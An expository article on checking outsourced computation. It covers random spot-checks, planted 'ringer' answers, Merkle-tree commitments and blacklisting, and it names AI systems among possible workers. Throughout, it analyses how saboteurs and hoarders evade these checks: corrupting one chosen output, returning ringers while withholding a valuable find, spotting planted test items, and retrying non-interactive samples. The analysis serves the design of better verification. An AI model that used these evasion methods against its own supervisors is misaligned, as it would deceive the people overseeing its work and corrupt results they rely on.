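# Spot-checks against lazy cheaters and targeted saboteurs

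## Who might cheat, and what a random check catches

Outsourced computation means running a large calculation on someone else's machines. A supervisor splits the job into pieces and sends them to workers, which might be volunteers' home computers, paid contractors or AI systems. A worker runs its pieces and sends back an answer, or output, for each. The supervisor usually sees only these outputs.

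In drug screening, for example, a laboratory can look for a molecule that sticks to a given protein by simulating the two together in many positions and computing an energy for each. A low energy suggests a good fit. Murugesan, a computer scientist at Purdue University, described a job of this kind with roughly 100 million energy calculations. A laboratory without enough computers can outsource the work to a stranger, but it is hard to tell just by looking at the results whether the worker computed them or made them up.

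The laboratory could recompute everything, but that would defeat the purpose. Some answers are easy to verify. Anyone who receives the factors of a large number, for example, can check them by multiplying. But Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008) point out in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* that verifying the output of many tasks takes as much work as producing it. To be sure of a protein-folding result, the supervisor has to repeat the computation. Even partial checking can use much of a project's resources. SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search radio telescope data for alien signals, found signs of tampering in fewer than 1% of its work units. Yet its coordinator, David Anderson, estimated that in some months half the project's resources went into finding cheaters (Biersdorfer, 2001, *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats*).

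Supervisors therefore spot-check a randomly chosen part of the outputs. If a supervisor picks n outputs out of N, each output has the same chance of being checked, q = n/N, called the check rate. In Murugesan's docking job, the supervisor repeated 1,000 calculations, or one in every 100,000. That may be more than enough or far too few, depending on what the worker did with the others.

### Lazy, hoarding and malicious workers

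Wenliang Du and Michael Goodrich (2005), in *Searching for High-Value Rare Events with Uncheatable Grid Computing*, distinguished three models of a cheating worker.

A lazy cheater skips work to save effort and does not care which outputs are wrong. SETI@home had some such cheaters. Belenkiy and colleagues recount that one user released a version of the program that did no computation and sent back bogus results, apparently to climb a public ranking of contributors.

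The hoarder does all the work but withholds a rare, valuable result. In a search for a secret cryptographic key, for example, nearly every output is "not here". A worker who finds the key can also answer "not here", then use the key or sell it.

The malicious worker wants the supervisor's result to be wrong, whether or not that saves effort. In *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit*, Monrose, Wyckoff and Rubin define a "cheating" worker as one who spends less time than an honest run takes, and a "malicious" worker as one who may spend any amount of time, even more than an honest run takes, to subvert the computation. They state that their audit is designed only for the cheating worker. Belenkiy and colleagues add that a malicious worker might also want to make the supervisor waste effort on checking.

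A targeted saboteur is a malicious worker who does almost everything correctly but corrupts a few outputs, perhaps only one, chosen for the harm this does. In the drug screen, the corrupted output might be the energy of the one molecule that would have worked. The saboteur saves no work this way, and may well have to do the whole job honestly first to find out which molecule that is.

In *Practical Verification of MapReduce Computation Integrity via Partial Re-execution*, Yoon and Liu (2020) studied MapReduce, a framework that spreads a large data-processing job over many machines. They describe workers who skip computation as relatively easy to detect, but note that one malicious worker's incorrect output can make the overall result wrong.

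### Motive is one thing, pattern another

Lazy workers often make many errors and malicious workers often make a few well-placed ones, but a worker's motive and pattern of errors are separate facts. The motive is what the worker gets out of cheating, which is either saved work or an outside gain, meaning anything a wrong output brings apart from pay and saved work. The pattern is how many outputs are wrong and whether the worker chose which ones. The chance that a random sample catches a cheater depends only on the pattern.

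Workers who cheat to save computing time tend to leave many errors, because if all pieces take about the same time to run, saving 5% of the time means skipping about 5% of the pieces. But running times can vary. Monrose and colleagues list this as a limitation of their audit, which works best when pieces have similar running times, and suggest weighting the sample by estimated running time when they don't. Without such weights, a worker who only wants to save time could skip one very long piece and leave a single error.

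Sabotage can also be as crude as the laziest cheating. In one of Yoon and Liu's simulated attacks, on a program that counts words, a compromised machine reported a count of 2 for each occurrence of a word instead of 1. The attack spoils every count that machine produces, so a supervisor who recomputes any one of them will detect it.

File storage adds a third combination, in which the errors are few but nobody chose them. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, considers companies that store other people's files. A company that secretly deletes data to sell the same disk space twice must delete a lot of it to make the fraud worthwhile. But a company that accidentally loses a few blocks of a file, and hides the loss to protect its reputation, is about as hard to catch by sampling as a saboteur, because so few blocks are missing.

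### The chance of catching at least one

Suppose k of the N outputs are bad, and the supervisor picks n of them at random and recomputes each. For now, suppose also that recomputing always exposes a bad output. The check fails only if all n picks happen to come from the N − k good outputs. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, there are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − k, n) of them contain nothing bad. So the chance of finding at least one bad output is

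P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).

A shorter version is accurate enough for most purposes. Each bad output escapes the sample with probability 1 − q. If the k escapes were independent, all of them would happen together with probability (1 − q)^k, which gives

P ≈ 1 − (1 − q)^k.

The approximation comes out slightly low, because a supervisor who never picks the same output twice wastes no picks. Ateniese and colleagues derive the exact formula for blocks of a stored file and trap it between two simple bounds:

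1 − (1 − k/N)^n ≤ P ≤ 1 − (1 − k/(N − n + 1))^n.

The lower bound is the formula Monrose and colleagues use for their audit. It describes a supervisor who might draw the same item twice.

Now take a worker who returns 10,000 outputs and a supervisor who checks 300 of them, a check rate of 3%.

| Bad outputs (k) | Average number in the sample | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | almost certain |
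| 100 | 3 | 95% |
| 50 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 20 | 0.6 | 46% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 3% |

A worker who skips 1,000 outputs is almost certain to be caught, escaping detection less than once in ten trillion tries. With the same amount of work by the supervisor, a worker who corrupts five outputs escapes detection about six times in seven.

The middle column is q × k. The chance of a catch is never higher than this number, and is close to it when the number is well below 1. When the number is well above 1, the sample will very probably contain something bad.

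If the *share* of bad outputs stays fixed, a random sample of a given size works about as well on a large job as on a small one, just as a poll of 1,000 people works about as well for a large country as for a small one. Ateniese and colleagues give the example of a file of 10,000 blocks, 1% of which the storage company has corrupted. Checking 460 random blocks catches this more than 99% of the time, and 460 would also be enough for a file of ten million blocks with 1% corrupted. But if the *number* of bad outputs stays fixed while the job grows, the same sample becomes less likely to catch any of them. A sample of 460 has a 4.6% chance of including a single bad block among 10,000, but only a 0.0046% chance among ten million.

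If each energy counts as a separate output, the docking job has 100 million outputs. With 1,000 of them checked at random, a worker who skips 1% of the job escapes about once in 23,000 tries, while a worker who falsifies one energy escapes 99,999 times in 100,000.

The formula also assumes that the worker cannot tell which outputs the supervisor will check. Monrose and colleagues wrote their system in Java and warn that a worker could exploit weaknesses in the language's random number generators to guess which pieces the audit would cover. They recommend hardware generators instead. A worker who learns the sample before handing over the answers can also compute only the sampled pieces and still look honest. In the protocol of Monrose and colleagues, the worker's side therefore submits a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of every intermediate state of the computation before the supervisor's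 side announces which states it wants to see. Murugesan used a similar commitment for the docking job, which also cut the data the worker had to send from 4.8 gigabytes to 4 megabytes.

### The number hidden in "99% detection"

The chance of catching a cheater depends on k, so any estimate of it assumes a value for k. In published figures, this assumption is often implicit in a rate.

Harth-Kitzerow and Munilla Garrido (2022), in *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace*, designed a checking scheme for small devices, such as a camera that sends its images to a nearby server, the contractor, which picks out the objects in each frame. The device divides its stream of images into i intervals, sends one random image from each interval to a second server, and compares the two answers. If the contractor falsifies a fixed share c of its answers, the chance of catching it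 is

p = 1 − (1 − c)^i.

In their example c is 0.1, and the device detects cheating with 99% confidence at an extra computing cost of less than 0.5%.

With c = 0.1, a 99% chance of detection takes 44 samples. For those samples to make up no more than 0.5% of the work, the job must contain at least 8,800 images, a little over two minutes of video at the 68 frames per second that the test machine managed. A contractor who falsifies a tenth of that job returns 880 wrong answers, and the check has a 99% chance of catching at least one of them.

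If the contractor instead falsifies only the frame that shows somebody climbing through a window, the chance of a catch is 0.5%, because the device checks one frame in each interval of 200. With ten false frames spread over the job, the chance is about 5%. These figures are consistent with Harth-Kitzerow and Munilla Garrido, who assume that contractors maximise their expected payoff and list "to save resources" as the contractor's reason for sending false answers. Such a contractor gains almost nothing from skipping one frame in 8,800. The 99% figure shouldn't be applied to a contractor with a different reason for cheating.

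The same conversion works on any claim of this type. A supervisor who checks 300 of 10,000 outputs at random could also truthfully claim a 99% chance of detecting a worker who gets about 150 of the 10,000 wrong.

The chance of catching a cheat also depends on what counts as one output. Monrose and colleagues imagine a worker who takes on 100 jobs of 100 units each and wants to do only 95% of the work. If the supervisor checks one random unit in every job, the worker's best plan is to skip five units in each, and the supervisor catches this with probability 0.994. If the supervisor spends the same effort on rerunning one whole job, the worker's best plan is to skip five whole jobs, and the probability of a catch falls to 0.05. Checking small, scattered pieces is the better design, since the worker skips the same amount of work and the supervisor checks the same amount in both cases.

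Checking one unit of every job is much better than rerunning one whole job in 100 at catching lazy workers, because they leave errors nearly everywhere. It is no better at catching a saboteur who corrupts a single unit of a single job. Under the first plan, the saboteur has a 1% chance of being caught, because the supervisor checks one of that job's 100 units. The chance is also 1% under the second plan, because the supervisor reruns one of the 100 jobs.

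### The smallest harmful number

The smallest harmful number, k*, is the fewest corrupted outputs that would achieve a saboteur's aim, and it depends on what that aim is. A careful saboteur corrupts only k* outputs, because each further error adds risk and no benefit. The chance of catching the saboteur is therefore about 1 − (1 − q)^k*.

Two saboteurs in the drug screen can both be malicious and have an outside gain, yet need to falsify very different numbers of outputs. One wants the laboratory to overlook a particular molecule. If a single low energy would have revealed that molecule, k* is 1. If the molecule fits well in a dozen neighbouring positions, the saboteur has to falsify all twelve, and k* is 12. The other wants to shift the average energy of the whole collection by 1% without changing any single value by more than 10%, so that nothing looks absurd. This saboteur must change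 at least a tenth of the outputs, which is ten million. A sample of 1,000 will almost always find the second saboteur but almost never the first.

Whether plain random re-checking works therefore depends on the number of errors, not on the motive behind them. Motive still matters because it helps the supervisor judge which aims to worry about. A worker who only wants to save effort has, in effect, a high minimum number of bad outputs, since skipping three out of 10,000 isn't worth the trouble. A hoarder with one find to conceal has a minimum of one, and so belongs with the saboteur in this calculation, even though the hoarder may wish the supervisor no harm. Motive and the pattern of errors matter in other ways for ringers, which are planted test items with known answers.

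When k* is 1, the formula becomes P = q. The supervisor must then check 95% of the outputs to catch such a saboteur with 95% probability, which leaves little point in outsourcing the job.

The value of k* depends on the task as well as the saboteur, so a supervisor can sometimes change it, most clearly in file storage. Ateniese and colleagues note that changing a single bit may destroy an encrypted file, so a file stored without redundancy can have a k* of 1. Before handing the file over, the client can apply an error-correcting code, which adds redundant blocks that the client can use to rebuild lost ones. One code that Ateniese and colleagues test turns every group of 100 blocks into 108 and can restore any eight that go missing. An attacker then has to destroy nine blocks in the same group, which raises k* from 1 to 9.

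In a file of 108,000 blocks with only nine missing, 460 random checks would find a missing block less than 4% of the time. In *Robust Remote Data Checking*, Curtmola, Khan and Burns (2008) describe the aim as a file that an attacker can damage only by deleting a large and therefore easily detectable amount of data. To achieve this, the client also has to hide which blocks belong together.

Ateniese and colleagues express the saboteur's problem as a product:

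P(successful attack) = P(damage) × (1 − P(detection)).

A saboteur has to corrupt enough to do damage, but not so much that the check is likely to catch the corruption. Harm often increases by degrees rather than starting at a sharp threshold. For example, an attacker who cannot see the groups has only some probability of ruining the file, and that probability rises with each deleted block. In those cases the threshold k* is a simplification, and the supervisor wants to know the maximum of harm times the chance of escaping detection, over all the numbers of errors a saboteur might choose.

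### Checks that miss

So far, a check that lands on a bad output has always exposed it. Real checks are often weaker. Let d be the probability that a check recognises a bad output when it looks at one. The supervisor catches a given bad output only by both sampling it and recognising it, which happens with probability q × d, so d simply joins the formula:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − qd)^k.

If a check detects a bad output only half the time (d = 0.5), the chance that 300 checks on 10,000 outputs catch at least one of 100 bad outputs is 78%, down from 95% with perfect checks. For five bad outputs the chance drops from 14% to 7%, and for one it drops from 3% to 1.5%. Against 1,000 bad outputs the weaker check hardly matters, since the chance of missing them all is still below one in a million. A weak check has many chances to catch a lazy worker but at most one chance to catch someone who produces a single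 bad output. Even a supervisor who checks every output catches a single bad one only with probability d.

A contractor who skips the work may still return the right answer by luck or by a good guess. For example, if the question is whether a stretch of telescope data contains an alien signal, the answer is nearly always no. Belenkiy and colleagues account for this by writing the probability of catching a contractor as the chance of a check times the chance that the answer is wrong. Monrose and colleagues make the same point about pieces of work that yield a single bit, which a worker can guess correctly half the time. If a shortcut gives the right answer with probability g, the supervisor catches a given skipped piece with probability q(1 − g). This is the same formula as for an imperfect check with d = 1 − g, so the two factors are easy to confuse. But after a lucky guess the supervisor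 still has a correct output, and the only harm is paying for work that wasn't done. For a saboteur g is zero, because a saboteur intends to return a wrong answer.

A harder problem is that d depends on the error as well as on the check. Yoon and Liu's system begins with a test that needs little computation and checks the path each machine took through the program's instructions. One simulated attacker inserted an extra step that blanked out words before counting them. This changed the path, so the test caught it. Another attacker changed the count from 1 to 2, which left the path unchanged, so the test missed it and only running the calculation again revealed the fraud. The same test on the same program therefore had a d of 1 for one kind of tampering and 0 for another.

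A supervisor who measures d on ordinary mistakes will get a figure that suits ordinary mistakes. That figure is probably close enough for the lazy cheater's errors too, because the lazy cheater does not care what the wrong answers look like. A saboteur who knows the check can pick an error that it tends to miss. The formula then needs the d for that error, which may be far below the average. Repeating the same check on more outputs may not help much, because the approximation treats each look as an independent chance to notice the error. If all k corrupted outputs exploit the same blind spot, the supervisor can sample every one of them and still find nothing.

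## Planted answers: what they prove and what they leave out

A supervisor who re-checks a sample repeats part of the job after the worker has finished. In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, Golle and Mironov (2001) had the supervisor do this work beforehand. The supervisor computes a few answers, known as ringers, hides them in the job and pays only if the worker finds them. A SpaceNews report described ringers as fake "hits" and explained that if a participant sends back the data without finding them, the company knows that the participant didn't search it.

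Ringers suit jobs where the worker searches a huge number of possibilities for the few that matter, and where a lazy cheater could otherwise just report "I found nothing".

### A search with ringers in it

Golle and Mironov describe a job by three things. The first is a function f, which the worker must evaluate on every input in its share of the job. The second is a screener, a small program that selects the input-output pairs worth reporting. The third is a payment scheme, which determines the worker's pay from its report.

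For example, a supervisor might have a message and its encrypted form and want the secret key that links them. Each worker gets a share of, say, a billion possible keys. The function f encrypts the message with a given key, and the screener reports any key whose output matches the encrypted text. The function has to be one-way, meaning easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so that the worker has no quicker way to find a matching key than to try them all.

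To plant ringers, the supervisor picks n keys at random from the worker's share and encrypts the message with each. The worker receives these n outputs together with the real target, and must report every key that produces any of them. The supervisor pays only if the worker reports all n planted keys. With ten ringers, the supervisor evaluates f ten times for a share of a billion keys.

How much work planted answers secure depends on how the worker decides what to do. Golle and Mironov assume a rational worker, who maximizes expected profit (pay minus the cost of computing) and so cheats only if that is expected to be more profitable than doing the whole job. A scheme's coverage constant is the share of the assigned work that this worker can be expected to complete.

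With plain ringers, the coverage constant is below 100% because the worker knows how many ringers to look for. The worker keeps searching until finding the last one, since stopping earlier would forfeit the whole fee. After that, further searching costs money and earns nothing. Domingues, Sousa and Silva (2007) point out in *Sabotage-tolerance and trust management in desktop grid computing* that a malicious participant can stop at that point and fake the rest.

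Golle and Mironov give the coverage as 1 − 1/n, but the exact average is slightly higher, at n/(n + 1). The n ringers fall at random points and cut the share into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the worker skips only the last gap. Ten ringers therefore secure about 91% of the work on average, and it takes 99 ringers to reach 99%.

### Hiding the last ringer

Adding bogus ringers is a repair that takes less work. The supervisor adds fake targets that no key in the worker's share will produce, and doesn't say how many there are. A worker who has matched seven targets out of ten can't tell whether the other three are fake or match keys the worker hasn't tried yet.

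The coverage depends on how the supervisor chooses the number of fakes. In a simple case, suppose the list has n planted targets, the supervisor tosses a coin for each to decide whether it is real or bogus, and the fee is more than twice the cost of computing the whole share.

Consider a worker with a fraction u of the share still to search and one target unmatched. Before the search began, that target had a probability of 1/2 of being bogus and a probability of u/2 of being real and lying in the part that is still unsearched. The worker has ruled out everything else, so the chance that the target lies ahead is

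(u/2) / (1/2 + u/2) = u/(1 + u),

which is never less than u/2. Stopping now saves a fraction u of the computing cost, but it loses the fee with a probability of at least u/2. Since the fee is more than twice the full cost, stopping is a bad bet at every stage, and more unmatched targets only make it worse.

The worker can safely stop early only after matching every target on the list. That requires all n coins to have come up "real", which has probability 1/2^n, and even then the unsearched remainder averages only 1/(n + 1) of the share. The coverage constant is therefore

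1 − 1/((n + 1) × 2^n).

| Planted targets (n) | Coverage, all real and number known | Coverage, coin toss for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 99.99% |

With five targets, the worker's expected shortfall drops from a sixth of the job to about a two-hundredth. The supervisor does no extra work, since a bogus target takes no more effort to make than a real one.

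Golle and Mironov also propose magic numbers, which don't require the supervisor to plant anything. The worker has to report every input whose output has a rare, recognisable feature, such as ending in twenty binary zeros. About 950 outputs in a billion do, so a worker who is assigned a billion inputs and reports 500 has probably searched about half of them. Magic ringers combine the two ideas by planting known inputs among the ones that occur naturally.

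### Where the proof needs a worker who only wants the fee

The argument for bogus ringers weighs the computing cost that a worker saves by stopping against the fee that it risks. This step assumes a rational worker, and it settles only whether the worker will keep searching, not whether it will report what it finds. A worker that cares only about the fee and the cost of computing has no reason to hide a key it has already found.

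Now suppose the worker is a hoarder who wants the key, perhaps because it opens a bank's messages. The worker evaluates all billion keys, returns every ringer and keeps the real key. Coverage is 100%, which is more than the scheme promises, and the supervisor pays in full. The supervisor has no reason to suspect the worker, because nearly every honest worker also returns only the ringers.

Ringers do worse here than random re-checks. A supervisor who re-evaluated 1,000 random keys out of the billion would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the withheld key, and more checks would raise that chance. With ringers the chance is zero, however many the supervisor plants, because the worker returns them all.

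To withhold the real match, the worker has to know which one it is. If the supervisor shuffles the list, the real target looks like any other, but in practice the worker may have other ways to identify it. The encrypted text may be public. A worker who takes on two shares can compare their lists, and if each share has its own ringers, the real target is the entry that appears on both. Anyone who plans to use the key probably also has other messages to try it on. Without such help, a worker who withholds one of its n + 1 matches at random will omit a ringer with probability n/(n + 1) and lose the fee. Planting decoys that look like valuable finds makes use of the same uncertainty.

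The coverage proof assumes that the worker has no outside gain, so only the fee and the saved computing are at stake. "Rational" is a slightly misleading name for this assumption because it is broader. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) describes rational workers, who seek to maximise their benefit, as "not destructively malicious", but a worker who sells a stolen key for a large sum is also maximising benefit.

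None of this refutes Golle and Mironov. According to their abstract, a participant in the stronger schemes can show, with high probability, that it completed most of its share, and a worker who steals the key has done that. The coverage constant is the chance that somebody evaluated the key, if it lay in that share. The supervisor can read it as the chance of hearing about the key only if the worker is also honest.

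### Fixing the answers before the check

Ringers of this kind need a function that the supervisor can run forwards to make targets, and many jobs don't have one. In 2004 Du and colleagues proposed commitment-based sampling, which goes back to re-checking random outputs but first makes the worker commit to all its answers.

The worker does this with a Merkle tree, which condenses a long list into one short fingerprint. Murugesan and Du illustrate it in *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery* with eight results, starting with 3 and 8. The worker hashes neighbouring results in pairs, so 3 and 8 give the hash C, and the next pair gives D. It then hashes C and D together to get A, and does the same on the other half of the list to get B. Finally, it hashes A and B together to get the root, R, and sends R to the supervisor.

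The supervisor picks its sample only after the worker has committed to R. If it asks for the second result, the worker sends 8, along with 3, D and B. The supervisor hashes 3 and 8 to get C, C and D to get A, and A and B to get the root. If this root differs from R, the worker has changed something since committing. If the roots agree, the supervisor still has to recompute the second result to check that 8 is correct.

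The commitment stops a worker from computing only the sampled answers. As Harth-Kitzerow and Munilla Garrido explain, an answer computed after the questions arrive fails because the worker can't show that it was in the tree. A worker who made up half the results can't replace them later, so each opened result has an even chance of exposing the fraud.

Murugesan and Du describe a docking job in which the worker computed ten billion scores and the supervisor checked 1,000. With the tree, the worker sent 0.53 megabytes instead of 20 gigabytes.

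Domingues and colleagues object that the worker has to build and store a tree that may be huge, and that rebuilding it puts a severe load on the supervisor. The first objection is fair, since a tree over ten billion scores contains about ten billion hashes. The second seems overstated, because the supervisor rebuilds only the branches it opens. Each branch is about 34 hashes long in this job, so 1,000 samples take about 34,000 hashes.

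Having to commit to its answers barely hinders a saboteur, because it doesn't want to change them later. It computes ten billion scores, falsifies one and builds the tree over the result. The branch above the false score is as consistent as any other, so the supervisor catches the fraud only by opening that score. If the supervisor opens 1,000 scores at random, the chance of this is one in ten million.

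Sometimes the worker can cheat without falsifying anything in the tree. Murugesan and Du imagine a customer who pays $200 for the 100 best matches out of 100 million. A worker could commit to 100 million correct scores and then leave the best one off the list. Every opened score would pass. The supervisor could notice the omission only if the sample happened to include the missing score and the supervisor compared each opened score with the list.

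Murugesan and Du also mention a version without the exchange of messages. Such versions usually calculate the sample from the root, so the supervisor doesn't have to send any questions. But the worker can then retry in private. If the sample includes a made-up result, the worker can alter one of its made-up results, which changes the root and therefore the sample.

Someone who skipped 1% of the ten billion scores would need about 23,000 attempts to pass a check of 1,000 samples. Those attempts would take a few million hashes, but the cheater would avoid computing 100 million scores. The supervisor can respond by enlarging the sample or making it slow to calculate. Neither helps much against a single false score, because the first attempt almost always succeeds.

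TIG, a protocol in which participants submit batches of solutions to set problems, checks the batches by combining Merkle trees with random samples. TIG's *Probabilistic Verification* says this makes it "irrational" to pad a batch with fake solutions. If half the batch is fake, three samples expose it with probability 87.5%, and the participant has then wasted the work on the real half. The reasoning is sound for padding, because a participant gains almost nothing from one fake in a thousand. But it wouldn't reassure someone who depended on one particular solution, since three samples from a thousand would catch a fake there only 0.3% of the time.

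### Ringers that pass for real finds

In *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations*, Szajda, Lawson and Owen (2003) extended ringers beyond code-breaking. Their adversary may be a lazy cheater, a hoarder or a malicious worker. One example is a business competitor who wants to spoil the computation, but only if there is no risk of getting caught.

The methods are called "hardening" because they make it more likely that the supervisor notices something abnormal, but they don't guarantee a correct result or prevent an adversary from disrupting the job.

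For jobs whose pieces don't depend on one another, Szajda and colleagues set out conditions that good ringers must meet. The supervisor must know the planted answers, and a known proportion of them must be results that the worker is supposed to report. The worker must not know how many ringers there are, and must not be able to tell them from other inputs, however many tasks it completes. The arrangement should also be no harder than giving every task to two workers. They conclude that a *rational* participant will then complete all the work, so the coverage argument has the same limit here as in code-breaking.

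The hardest condition to satisfy is that workers can't recognise the ringers. Domingues and colleagues explain that test items are easy to spot if they take less computing than real tasks, and a worker can then answer those correctly and fake everything else. They add that early versions of SETI@home sent test items separately from the real work, which made the items nearly useless against a hostile participant.

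Szajda and colleagues show how a small change in the job can make good ringers hard to produce. A supervisor that knows both the original message and its encrypted form can make a ringer by encrypting the message with any key. But if it has only the encrypted text and wants every key that turns this into plausible English, a ringer has to be a wrong key that happens to produce plausible English. Finding such keys may take more computation than having two workers do every task.

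Planted answers are also harder to disguise in optimisation problems, because the worker can rank the results. In the travelling salesman problem, the worker looks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list. Suppose the supervisor plants some routes of length 100 and says that any route of exactly this length is worth reporting. A worker who keeps finding shorter routes will realise that the 100s are ringers. Szajda and colleagues point out that this worker can return the ringers, which prove that the search was done, and withhold the better routes.

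Better ringers are also hard to make. If the supervisor finds good routes with a known shortcut method, the workers can run the same method and see which routes are probably planted. If the supervisor finds them by searching, it does much of the workers' job itself.

Szajda and colleagues get around this by letting the workers produce the ringers. The supervisor first takes a small proportion of the tasks, gives each one to two randomly chosen workers, and compares their answers. It keeps the best confirmed results and plants them in the remaining tasks. In their example, 2% of the tasks are virtually certain to contain at least 100 of the 10,000 best results in the whole job. Duplicating those tasks adds 2% to the computing, compared with 100% for duplicating everything. But the tasks go out in two waves, so a single job takes at least twice as long.

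The wording of the instructions can also weaken the check. If the supervisor lists the lengths of the planted routes, workers can identify them. If it asks for the ten best routes in each share, a share with many good routes may push some planted routes off the list, so a missing one doesn't prove that the worker cheated. Szajda and colleagues prefer to ask for every route below a cutoff length that includes all the planted routes, even though the supervisor may receive more routes than it wants.

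Ringers are least likely to catch a worker who withholds the best route, which is the one the supervisor most wants. The ringers come from the first 2% of the tasks, so there is about a 98% chance that the best route lies in the rest and beats every ringer. A worker who finds a route far shorter than anything else in its share therefore has good reason to think that nobody planted it, though withholding it is still a gamble.

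Domingues and colleagues doubt that the approach is practical at all, because it is so difficult to automatically generate ringers that workers can't recognise. This seems too harsh for optimisation, since the first wave does generate them automatically. The criticism applies much better to the plausible-English search, where every candidate is hard to find and a first wave might not turn up any.

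### When every output counts

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer runs a random experiment many times to estimate a probability. A starting number called a seed determines the sequence of runs, so they aren't truly random, and the same program with the same seed always gives the same estimate.

In Szajda and colleagues' scheme, the supervisor makes a ringer by running one seed itself. It then sends the worker a list of, say, 20 seeds that includes that one, and the worker has to return an estimate for each. The worker doesn't know which answer the supervisor already has, so it can't safely skip any. The supervisor does a twentieth of the work. It should use a different known seed for each worker, because two workers who compare lists may otherwise see which seed they share.

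In the simulation, a ringer does offer some protection against sabotage. In the key search, the worker knew which match to hide, so it could still return all the ringers. In the simulation, every seed yields an output the worker must report, and none stands out. A worker who falsifies one estimate out of 20 has a 5% chance of hitting the ringer, the same as the chance that a random re-check of one output in 20 would catch it.

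A saboteur also tends to need more false estimates to do harm, because the supervisor averages all the estimates. Suppose a worker supplies 1% of them and can't change any by more than 10% without attracting attention. Even if it falsifies all of its estimates, it moves the average by only 0.1%.

Some jobs can't include planted answers. The search for very large Mersenne primes, which have the form 2^p − 1, tests each candidate with a long chain of calculations in which every step needs the result of the one before. A known answer can't be planted partway through the chain, and one wrong step can make the final result wrong.

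For these jobs, Szajda and colleagues share a few tasks among slightly more machines and cut the chains into segments. After each segment, the supervisor compares the results of any task that two machines worked on, then shuffles the tasks and hands out the next segment. With four tasks, five machines and ten segments, a machine that cheats in every segment gets caught 99% of the time, one that cheats in two segments 64% of the time, and one that cheats in a single segment 40% of the time. The method uses 25% more computing. Szajda and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not protect well" against a malicious adversary who cheats just once. They add that an uncaught error does more damage here than in separate tasks, because the next machine starts from the wrong result.

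## Re-checking, blacklisting and duplicate work in volunteer computing

Besides sampling outputs and planting answers, a supervisor with many workers can record which workers have failed a check, refuse them further jobs, and send the same job to several workers to see whether they agree. Volunteer computing projects, which run on strangers' home computers, use all of these methods, and much of the research on sabotage by workers grew out of these projects.

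### Banning a worker that fails once

In *Volunteer Computing*, his MIT doctoral thesis, Sarmenta (2001) asked how a project that lets anyone join can stop malicious volunteers from ruining its results. In his model, a fraction f of the workers are saboteurs. Each saboteur returns a wrong answer with probability s on every job, independently of its other jobs and of the other saboteurs. The supervisor checks each job with probability q. If a worker fails a check, the supervisor bans it (Sarmenta calls this blacklisting), discards everything it has returned so far and gives those jobs to other workers.

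Throwing out a worker's old results when it fails a check makes a low check rate much more effective. The supervisor can remove a wrong answer without checking it, as long as the worker that sent it fails some other check before the batch of jobs is finished.

Let w be the number of jobs each worker does in a batch. On any one job, the supervisor catches a saboteur with probability qs, so the saboteur survives the whole batch with probability (1 − qs)^w. If it survives, its errors stay in, and they make up a share s of its results. The share of wrong answers among all accepted results is therefore

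f × s × (1 − qs)^w / (1 − f + f × (1 − qs)^w).

The denominator is the share of workers still in the project at the end. It is at least 1 − f, because honest workers pass every check in this model. Putting 1 − f in its place can only make the fraction larger, so the error rate is at most

f/(1 − f) × s × (1 − qs)^w.

Now let the saboteurs choose s. With a high s they make many errors but rarely survive, and with a low s they survive but do little harm. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − qs = wqs, so their best choice is s = 1/(q(w + 1)). At that value the chance of survival is (w/(w + 1))^w, which is close to 1/e, or 37%, when w is large. Substituting this gives Sarmenta's bound:

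error rate < f/(1 − f) × 1/(q × w × e).

Suppose 5% of the workers are saboteurs, the supervisor checks 10% of the jobs and each worker does 50 of them. The most damaging saboteurs give wrong answers on about ten jobs each and have a 37% chance of escaping detection. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 0.4% of accepted results, or 39 wrong answers in a batch of 10,000. Without any checks, the saboteurs could have produced 500. The checks add only about 11% to the work.

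Doubling the number of jobs each worker does in a batch halves the error rate. This is because a saboteur can expect to get at most 1/(qe) errors accepted, or 3.7 in this example, however many jobs it does.

### One chosen job

Unlike a saboteur that falsifies results at random, a targeted saboteur might do 49 jobs correctly and falsify only the fiftieth, the one it wants to corrupt. The supervisor checks that job with probability 10%, so the false answer gets through 90% of the time. Blacklisting doesn't lower that rate, because the worker makes no other errors that could expose it.

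A saboteur with a single target may have less than a 10% chance of being caught. The 10% figure applies only if the supervisor draws its checks from the real jobs and verifies the answers afterwards, which is one method Sarmenta allows. The supervisor can instead slip in extra jobs with known answers, but the saboteur passes these as easily as it returns ringers.

Targeted sabotage stays well within the 0.4% bound. If all ten saboteurs in a project of 200 workers falsified one chosen job each, about nine of the 10,000 accepted results would be wrong, an error rate of 0.09%. By this measure, a targeted saboteur is less of a threat than a coin-tosser, because it gets 0.9 errors accepted on average instead of 3.7.

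Sarmenta designed the model for sabotage, but he counted every error equally. This suits the jobs he considered most promising for the method, such as rendering an image, where nobody notices a few scattered wrong pixels. For jobs that can't tolerate any errors, he recommended a much lower target error rate. If a single error in ten batches of 100 jobs would ruin the computation, and the supervisor accepts a 1% risk, the error rate has to be at most one in 100,000.

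That is a sensible target when a single false result is enough to do harm, but checks and bans alone are a slow way to reach it. With the figures above, each worker would have to do about 19,000 jobs per batch. Even then, the target would hold only against saboteurs that err at random, because a worker that falsifies one chosen job out of 19,000 still escapes 90% of the time.

Redoing a banned worker's old jobs also helps only if the harm can be undone. A laboratory that dropped a molecule because of a false score can reconsider it after catching the worker a week later. But if a hoarder has found the key to a bank's messages and read them, having somebody else search the same keys won't make the messages secret again. Harm may also be irreversible within a computation. Sarmenta's supervisor may use the results of one batch to prepare the next, and he assumes that it can't return to earlier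 batches.

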